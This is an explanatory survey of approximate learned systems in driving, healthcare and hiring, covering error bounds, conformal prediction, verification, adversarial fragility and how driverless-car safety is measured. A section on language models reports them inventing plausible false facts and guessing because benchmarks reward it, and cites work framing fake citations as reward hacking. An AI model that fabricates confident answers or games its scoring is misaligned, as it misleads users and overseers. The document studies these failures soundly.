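# Approximate AI systems in high-stakes decisions: evidence from driving, healthcare and hiring

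## What it means for a learned system to give approximate answers

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Car makers use such systems to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to estimate which patients will become seriously ill, and employers use them to sort job applications. Their answers are often right, and on some tasks more often than a person's. But the answers are approximate, in the sense that each has some probability of being right and comes with no proof that it is.

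A driverless car's software receives each frame from the front camera as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. A neural network multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces a score for each kind of object, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian". Another part of the software compares this score with a threshold, say 0.5, and the car slows down. No step in this arithmetic checks whether there is a person on the road. The same frame will usually get the same score again, even if it shows no pedestrian. The score depends only on the frame's numbers and the stored weights, so people have to measure how often it coincides with a real pedestrian.

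Sorting a list is different because one can define a correct result exactly. The output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof can then cover every possible list, including lists that nobody has tried. Ordinary software can still have bugs. De Gouw and de Boer failed to verify TimSort, the standard sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, because it had a bug that could crash a program. By their count, the routine was on billions of devices. Knowing the exact conditions that triggered the bug made it possible to repair the routine and prove that the repaired version never crashes in that way. Nobody can write a comparable definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why systems have to learn this from examples.

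### Training and what it leaves open

The most common kind of training starts from examples with the right answer attached, such as images with the label "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A loss function puts a number on each mistake, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the average of these numbers small. Varshney and Alemzadeh, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), write the average over m examples in the standard way:

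R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here h is the model, x₁ is the first input, y₁ is its correct label, and L is the loss. Users care about a different quantity, the expected loss on the cases the system will handle later. Nobody can calculate it because those cases are not yet available.

A model can have zero training error and still be wrong about new cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a buyer who has tried some mangoes from a market and wants to predict from colour and softness which of the others are good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a model is a way of dividing the square into good and bad regions. Any number of divisions get every tasted mango right but disagree about the untasted ones, so training error gives no reason to pick one of them over another.

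In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how large the gap between training and test accuracy can be. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. It classified 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures correctly. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training pictures, but only 9.78% on the test pictures, about as good as guessing. Nobody could have told from the training error alone which of the two networks would classify new pictures well.

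The network with the true labels fitted its examples perfectly and still did well on new pictures, which is puzzling because classical statistics treats a perfect fit as a warning sign. A popular explanation is that training favours simple models. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good results on new cases. It therefore makes sense to call the output of such a network a heuristic, because people rely on it for its past success without fully knowing why it works.

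Proofs about learned components exist on a small scale. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) trained small blocks, on three language models, to answer yes-or-no questions that require following a chain of statements about people. It proved that all 23 blocks that learned the task answer correctly at every size, under a few stated conditions, and a computer also checked the proof for nine of them. The same method rejected a block that had passed 3,000 random tests. Those tests had let the block run until it settled, but its answer is needed at an earlier step, where it was still wrong. The proofs take the block's inputs as given. How well the language model reads those inputs was measured rather than proved, and for a system that relies on a camera, reading the input is most of the problem.

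### Why learned components fit poorly into safety engineering

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the fullest official account of what this means for engineers. Its committee concludes that the predictions of a neural network are "always approximate and uncertain", and it gives five reasons why learned components are hard to build into systems that can injure people:

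- Learning is statistical. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss guarantees nothing about new images. Formal bounds on the loss exist, but they make assumptions that don't hold in practice.
- A model deserves no trust on inputs that its training data don't cover, and coverage is hard to define. An image has so many pixels that every image is far from every other, and developers often train on data that somebody collected for another purpose.
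- Given one new input, existing methods have difficulty deciding whether the training data cover it.
- Engineers can't look inside a large network and find the gaps, because they can't tell how the network defines the features it picks out.
- Small deliberate changes can cause large mistakes. In one well-known case a change invisible to the eye led a network called AlexNet to label a school bus as an ostrich.

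Safety engineers normally specify what each component must do, list the ways it can fail, and check it against the specification. A learned component is trained on examples instead of built to a specification. A 5% error rate is considered excellent on a standard image test, but the failure target for a critical subsystem can be below one in a billion. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

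An accuracy percentage can also hide consistent mistakes. Kästner's textbook on building software around learned models, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), warns against treating a model's mistakes like the random failures of a machine part. A spare steel axle helps because whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does. A second copy of a model, however, makes the same mistake on the same input, and even separate models tend to make similar mistakes if they learned from the same data. In the chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner imagines an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs, for whom that average is nearly irrelevant.

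Kästner advises treating such a detector as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system around it, for example with fenced tracks and pressure sensors in the doors. This seems right. The missing proof also shouldn't be given too much weight, because human drivers, doctors and recruiters can't prove that their next judgement will be correct either. Whether a learned system does better or worse than they do has to be measured.

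### The vocabulary of errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. A model that learned from one hospital's MRI scanner can lose accuracy on images from another machine. The National Academies also describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track. An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike those in the training data, such as a unicyclist in front of a car whose training images showed people only on foot.

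A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a car's pedestrian detector is well calibrated, about 93 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.93 are real pedestrians. This is useful, but nobody can tell from the score which seven are wrong. Calibration is also an average over a particular set of cases, and it may not hold when the cases change.

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a safe default, as when a hiring tool sends an unusual résumé to a recruiter without scoring it. A common rule is to abstain when a case lies close to the line between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this works when many training examples are nearby. Where there are few or none, the line's position is nearly arbitrary, so a strange case can lie far from it and get an answer that looks confident. Abstention also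 takes time. A doctor may have an hour to look at a referred case, but a car with a fraction of a second can at best stop in a reasonable way.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a hospital tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Even with these rates, 95 of the tool's 135 alarms are false. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more patients with sepsis but also raise more false alarms.

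### Risk, and why hiring belongs here

A wrong answer does more harm in some settings than in others, and engineers account for this by measuring risk. In its simplest form, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 trips and costs $1,000 carries the same risk, $1 per trip, as one that occurs once in a million trips and costs $1 million.

No system has zero risk, so engineers need a notion of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below that level. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out the level among themselves, because it isn't a technical fact. It differs between passenger and military flights of the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than an airline passenger would today. The committee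 notes that setting the level too high endangers people, while setting it too low blocks useful inventions.

Varshney and Alemzadeh think that multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity isn't enough for learned systems. Nobody knows the probability when the inputs are unfamiliar, so making these systems safe also requires reducing that uncertainty. They add that a training loss usually measures how far a prediction is from the truth, not how much it harms people. For example, a loss that only counts errors gives the same penalty for missing a real pedestrian as for detecting one who isn't there.

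Hiring falls outside the engineering definition of safety-critical. The National Academies committee describes harm as typically injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Its table of safety-critical systems includes collision avoidance in cars and diagnostic assistance in medicine, but nothing related to recruitment. A wrongly rejected applicant is not injured but may lose a job, its income and part of a career. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's broader definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm once the severity of its effect on people passes some threshold. "High-stakes" suits all three fields better because it covers any decision whose errors seriously harm the person concerned.

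### Who acts on the answer

How much damage an approximate answer does depends partly on whether a person can intervene before it is acted on. For cars, the engineering society SAE defines a standard scale of six automation levels in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
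| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set limits | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 assist a driver, who must supervise constantly. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, stresses this in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. Levels 4 and 5 are driverless. A Level 4 car works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses Waymo's robotaxis as the present example.

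The levels describe the roles designers intended, and people don't always keep to them. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. Advertising and everyday talk also blur the distinctions between levels. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times. Its own chart, however, describes Level 3 as "not widely available", and in 2025 the National Academies committee identified a Mercedes system offered in California and Nevada as Level 3. A crash in a Level 2 car is evidence about a person and a machine together, and it shouldn't be counted as a failure of driverless operation.

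Medical tools can also be divided into those that give advice and those that act. Programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan or send a nurse a sepsis alert give advice, though alerts are more intrusive, and people start to dismiss them when there are too many. A pump that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would be acting. Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for surgical robots, based on the driving scale but adapted to the step-by-step nature of surgery.

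Some hiring tools rank applicants for a recruiter to read, and others reject applicants before a recruiter sees them. Ranking can have the same effect as rejection. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the other 370 people are effectively rejected. Mistaken rejections are also unusually hard to notice because an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may cause a crash that can be investigated.

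## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about a learned system

A guarantee is a statement proved to hold for every case, or for a stated share of cases, under stated assumptions. Some guarantees for learned systems are surprisingly easy to obtain, but most are about averages and depend on assumptions that may not hold for a road, a hospital ward or a set of job applications.

### What a test on fresh cases proves

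Developers usually keep back some examples that play no part in training. Suppose a hospital tries a diagnostic tool on 10,000 such cases and finds 200 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. These cases may happen to be easier than usual. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far chance can flatter the result:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test cases and δ is the risk the hospital will accept of the bound being wrong. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3.2%. This bound is looser than necessary, and a calculation tailored to rare errors lowers it to about 2.25%. Both bounds hold for any model, regardless of its size or how well anyone understands its workings.

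The guarantee holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. Ten thousand frames from a single drive don't qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Using the test cases to choose the model also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tries 1,000 models on them and keeps one with 2% error, the limit on that model's true error rate rises from 3.2% to about 4.2%.

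Training examples are much worse evidence, because training picks the model to fit them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of the bound on the gap between training error and true error. The bound depends on d/n, where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples that the family of models can fit however those examples are labelled. Zhang and colleagues' network fitted random labels perfectly, which suggests that its d is at least n, and that would make the bound useless.

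The same-source assumption causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose 1% of the hospital's real patients are children, the test included only adults, and the tool is wrong for 2% of adults and 40% of children. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.38%, which is still below the 3.2% limit, so a hospital that monitored only the average would miss the problem. Among a million patients, the 10,000 children would get 4,000 wrong answers, a sixth of all the tool's mistakes. No calculation on the 10,000 test cases could have revealed this, because none of them was a child.

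### Sets of answers that usually contain the right one

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, which contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. For a camera system with a target of 90%, it works like this:

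1. Take the trained network and 500 fresh images with known labels.
2. For each image, subtract the network's score for the true label from 1. The result is large when the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest and take the 451st, because 90% of 501, rounded up, is 451. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, list every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

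If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.70, "cyclist" 0.20 and "signpost" 0.10, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 500, its result is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%.

This argument holds even if the network is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the right label often enough, but only because they would be large random selections of labels. A set that contains both "pedestrian" and "empty road" may satisfy the guarantee without settling whether the car should brake.

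The 90% is also an average over all kinds of cases. It might come from sets that contain the right answer 91% of the time for 98% of people, but only 41% of the time for the other 2%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. A patient would rather have conditional coverage, meaning a 95% chance that the range is right for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

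Without assumptions about the data, no method can provide conditional coverage in a useful form. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem for features that vary continuously, such as blood pressure. It shows that any method that achieves conditional coverage for every possible source of data must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. This is because no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, and unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, earlier outcomes provide no information about the new patient.

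Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The misses then affect only 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fall within one tenth of the population, they affect 5% of that tenth. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this kind of crude solution when the features vary continuously, without further assumptions about the data. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 2% of patients would take 99.8% coverage overall, and the sets or ranges would usually be too large to help.

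A hospital or an employer can guarantee coverage for groups it names in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, if it has enough calibration cases from each. This is probably its most practical option, but it protects only the groups that somebody thought of. Other compromises add assumptions about the data. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that obtains approximate guarantees for individual cases by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

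### Training in one place and working in another

Developers often have plenty of labelled examples from one place and few or none from the place where they want to use the system. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this situation. One of the bounds from this line of work, which Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes out in symbols, has four parts:

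error in the new place ≤ lowest error achievable in the old place + sampling error + disagreement between the right answers in the two places + difference between the two mixes of cases

The bound on a model's error in a new setting holds with high probability for a family of models with a finite VC dimension. More data from the original setting reduces only the sampling error. The correct label for the same input can also differ between settings, for example because two hospitals define sepsis differently. Nobody can measure this difference without some labelled cases from the new setting.

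A large value in an upper bound doesn't prove that a system will fail. For that one needs impossibility theorems, which Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) supplied in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Developers commonly assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. That sounds like enough, but it isn't. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out two ways in which learning can still fail:

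- One model is accurate in both places, but the inputs differ so much that the old data don't reveal which model it is.
- The inputs from the two places look alike to the family of models, but no model in the family is accurate in both.

Success therefore requires similar inputs in both places and a model that works well in both, and developers can't confirm from unlabelled data that such a model exists. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training cases that resemble those in the new place. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues found pairs of tasks that a developer can't tell apart from the training data, where this reweighting greatly improves results on one task and badly worsens them on the other.

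Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed to adapt a system to a new setting grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, so a hospital can collect thousands of its own scans without paying a radiologist to label each one.

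These are all worst-case results, and a real pair of hospitals may be much easier than the pairs in the proofs. A car trained in Phoenix may still drive well in Boston, but its success in Phoenix can't establish that without further assumptions. This is a strong argument for external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it.

### Proving a property of the network itself

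Formal verification uses a network's weights to try to prove that a property holds for every input in some range, rather than checking a sample of cases. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same if each pixel of a given image changes by no more than a small amount.

A toy network takes the brightness x of one pixel, calculates h = max(0, 2x − 1) and returns the score 0.9 − h. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then h is between 0 and 0.2, so the score is at least 0.7 and stays above a threshold of 0.5. This proves that infinitely many inputs pass the threshold without running the network on any of them.

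A ReLU unit computes max(0, x), which is zero until x passes zero and then rises in a straight line. Verifying a network is easy once it is clear which side of zero each unit's input is on. However, 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of sides, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

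Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because the search for an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. One can build ReLU networks that imitate logic puzzles, so that a violating input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but a fast method of finding one that worked on every network would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Particular networks may still be easy to verify.

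Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing verification methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or let only a limited number of input values vary. They think these methods are unlikely to scale to modern networks, which have millions or billions of neurons. Traditional verification already has trouble with ordinary programs of several thousand lines. The 2026 proofs in *Attention at Absolute Zero* also covered small blocks rather than a whole language model.

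The other obstacle is the lack of a specification, which faster computers would not remove. Local robustness covers only images close to one that somebody has already labelled. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian in that image, a verifier may prove that the network also misses the pedestrian in every neighbouring image. A full guarantee would require a definition of a pedestrian, and nobody can write one that covers people in carnival costumes and people half hidden behind a van.

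Bensalem and colleagues therefore recommend statistical guarantees, which set an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling it out. These guarantees weight each possible input by how often it occurs in use. This is sensible, but it again assumes that someone knows the mix of cases the system will handle.

### Accurate networks that tiny changes can fool

Why can an invisible change turn a school bus into an ostrich? One possible answer comes from Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. They consider tasks in which the input is a list of two or more numbers between 0 and 1 and the right answer is either 0 or 1. The developer chooses the size of a ReLU network in advance, as is normal, and draws the training and test examples at random from one source. For infinitely many such tasks and sources, the following statements are all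 true with high probability, provided there are enough examples:

- Some network of the chosen size minimises the training loss and gets every training and test example right.
- Every network of that size, including the successful one, gives wrong answers close to some of these examples. A single tiny change, which affects at most two of the input numbers, is enough for a whole group of them.
- A network of a different size gets all the examples right and also stays right in a small region around each.

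Standard training can't find the stable network because that network's size has to depend on the data. Judging from the proof, the instability seems to arise because the successful network relies on a feature that matches the labels well but flips under a tiny change. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adding altered images to the training set, a common defence, can't solve the problem as long as the network's size is fixed. They say that solving it requires a different method, but don't claim that it is unsolvable.

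For this conclusion to hold, the number of examples has to exceed a constant times [(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × …]^1.5, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 100 units, this is about a million times the constant. For ten layers of 1,000 units, it is about 10⁴⁵ times the constant, which is more examples than anyone will ever have.

The region in which the better network is provably stable is also extremely small. If the constant were 1, then with a million training examples and a probability of 95%, the region would extend less than 10⁻²⁹ from each example, whereas neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image differ by 1/255. The theorem proves that a network can be highly accurate but unstable even when another network exists that is both accurate and stable. It doesn't show that this happened with the school bus, and the evidence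 that real networks are fragile still comes from experiments.

A second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues shows that some networks come close to minimising a standard training loss, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute them with probability above one half. Together, the two theorems give reason to distrust the common argument that a neural network must be able to learn a task because some neural network can represent it.

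### Why language models guess

A language model that summarises a patient's notes or an applicant's career can make a different kind of mistake, called a hallucination, in which it adds a plausible but false detail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

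They trace such answers partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's own probabilities can serve as a judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds a certain threshold. In the simplest version, this leads to the following bound:

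error in writing ≥ 2 × (error in judging) − (number of valid statements / number of wrong ones) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at that threshold, which is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in real text. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the set of plausible statements is finite. It holds for any model, but the bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss.

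Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

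The exact bound subtracts 2/364 (each birthday has 364 wrong dates), δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. With N = 100 million, the 20% becomes about 18%, minus δ. With N = 10,000, the last term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other, and that each can be written in only one way. A 2024 version had a similar weakness. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version's general form becomes uninformative without a further assumption when the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

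None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues observe that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues disagree and offer a proof that every model must fail somewhere. But they construct the task from the models' answers, choosing a question for each model and defining the correct answer as one that model did not give, so the proof shows little about questions people actually ask. They also cite problems that no program can solve in every case, such as determining whether a given program will ever stop. These problems make errors unavoidable for a system that always answers, but not for one that may decline.

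Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that persists in finished models to the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded this way and the other gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

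Their solution is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that is right 75% of the time gains an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points per guess.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. It compared each model with a more careful version that answered twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore favour the version that makes about three times as many mistakes. When the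 questions stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the careful version scored higher for all four models. With penalties of three or nine points, all four standard versions scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

This is convincing evidence that common tests discourage abstention, but weaker evidence of how much guessing they cause, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading schemes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but doesn't separate the two by experiment.

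### The objection that people and ordinary software are approximate too

Most ordinary software runs without a proof of correctness, so learned systems are not unusual in lacking one. Some errors are also unavoidable for anyone, because the input doesn't determine the answer. If a scan is so blurred that experts disagree about it, neither a radiologist nor a network can always be right.

Even well-understood calculations have limits. One example is linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints. Computers store many numbers inexactly, including 1/3. *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) shows that with inexact inputs, for some classes of linear programming problems, no algorithm can always get K digits of the solution right, though a fast algorithm can get K − 2 digits right. Mathematicians still relied on linear programming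 in the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, so approximation alone is no reason to reject a method.

A formula defines the right answer to a linear program, so one can say how many digits of a computed answer are wrong and prove limits on the error. No one has such a formula for "pedestrian" or "good applicant". Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers can aim for software that is possibly perfect, but that failures in learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. People have no formula for a pedestrian either, so the lack of one distinguishes learned systems from ordinary software but not from human decision-makers.

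The more important difference between learned systems and people is the kind of mistakes they make. Drivers do worse when they are tired, drunk or driving in the dark, and societies have responded with rest rules, breath tests and street lights. A doctor who checks a colleague's work has a good idea of what the colleague might have overlooked. Nobody has comparable experience with a system that may perform excellently in fog but change its answer because a few pixels were altered. Such a system's errors can be much harder to anticipate and catch than a person's, even when the error rates are equal.

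Learned systems also repeat their mistakes. If ten recruiters each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in 10 million. If the ten employers instead use copies of one tool that wrongly rejects 20% of such applicants, and the applicant sends each the same résumé, the chance is 20%. The real difference is smaller because recruiters share training and prejudices, so their judgments aren't fully independent. But Kästner's warning about a second copy of a model applies to a whole labour market as well as to a single train.

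Copies also have an advantage, because a company can send a correction to every car in its fleet overnight, which is impossible with human drivers. But the corrected network is a new model, so the limit calculated from the old model's 10,000 test cases doesn't apply to it. If the developers used those cases to make the correction, they need new ones to test it.

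## Why rare failures are hard to measure and costly to ignore

A hospital that finds 200 mistakes in 10,000 test cases has plenty of failures to count, but a company testing driverless cars hopes to see no deaths. If it sees none, it can still learn little about how often deaths will happen.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would take surprising luck, so one can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that one can't reject is the solution of

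(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system has probability p of failing on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, for example, a system may still fail once in every 100. A test that lasts only as long as the average time between failures is too short, because a system that fails once per million hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through a million hours without failing.

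*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Cars with a higher death rate than people would have at most a 5% chance of such a record, but this doesn't mean that cars with that record have a 95% chance of being as safe as people.

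Stronger claims take much more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
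| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths. A larger fleet of 2,500 cars could drive 275 million miles in six months, but it would still need about 20 years to drive 11 billion. Comparisons between real driverless fleets and human drivers therefore rely on crashes and injuries, which happen often enough to measure.

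The death rate from human driving is also uncertain and changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and people don't report all crashes and injuries. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their cars on easy roads with human averages that include difficult ones.

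### What a software update does to the count

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same, so any change to the code invalidates the evidence from earlier miles, as Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021). Koopman adds that updates may come every week and that the surroundings change too. If 2,500 cars received new software weekly and only miles on the latest version counted, the company would never have more than 10.5 million miles of evidence. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 29 per 100 million miles, 26 times the human rate.

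Discarding a car's driving record seems too strict after an update that only changes the music player. After an update to the driving software, it is hard to say how much of the old record still applies, because engineers can't tell from the new weights which situations the car will handle differently.

A trend of past improvement doesn't establish that the latest software is safe. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of records from Waymo's test cars, including 528 disengagements, in which control passes from the car to a human driver. Their best estimate was that the cars had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests. But if the latest update made the car much worse, the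 forecast would not change until after the next failure, which could be a fatal crash.

### Bayesian replies

Bayesian methods can reduce the required miles by including evidence from before the road test. They start with a probability for each possible death rate and revise these probabilities as the miles accumulate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered an assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and who assumes almost nothing about the remaining 10%. The method therefore assumes the worst case for that 10%, which is that the cars are only slightly more dangerous than people, because those are the unacceptable cars most likely to produce a clean record.

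The odds that the cars are acceptable start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so a clean record must be about 2.1 times as likely for safe cars as for dangerous ones. After n miles this ratio is roughly e^(0.0000000109 × n), which reaches 2.1 at about 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million.

Most of this saving comes from the initial 90% confidence, which somebody has to justify. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the method requires 476 million miles, more than the simple rule does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a backup system that uses no machine learning and has only a simple task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify such a system by conventional methods. Still, according to the 2019 paper, nobody has solved how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from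 cars.

Under this method, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the formula allows for the possibility that safe cars would be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that these cars are not safe.

Miles driven before an update can count partly as evidence that the new version is safe. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The second figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct reasons to think the old version very safe but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

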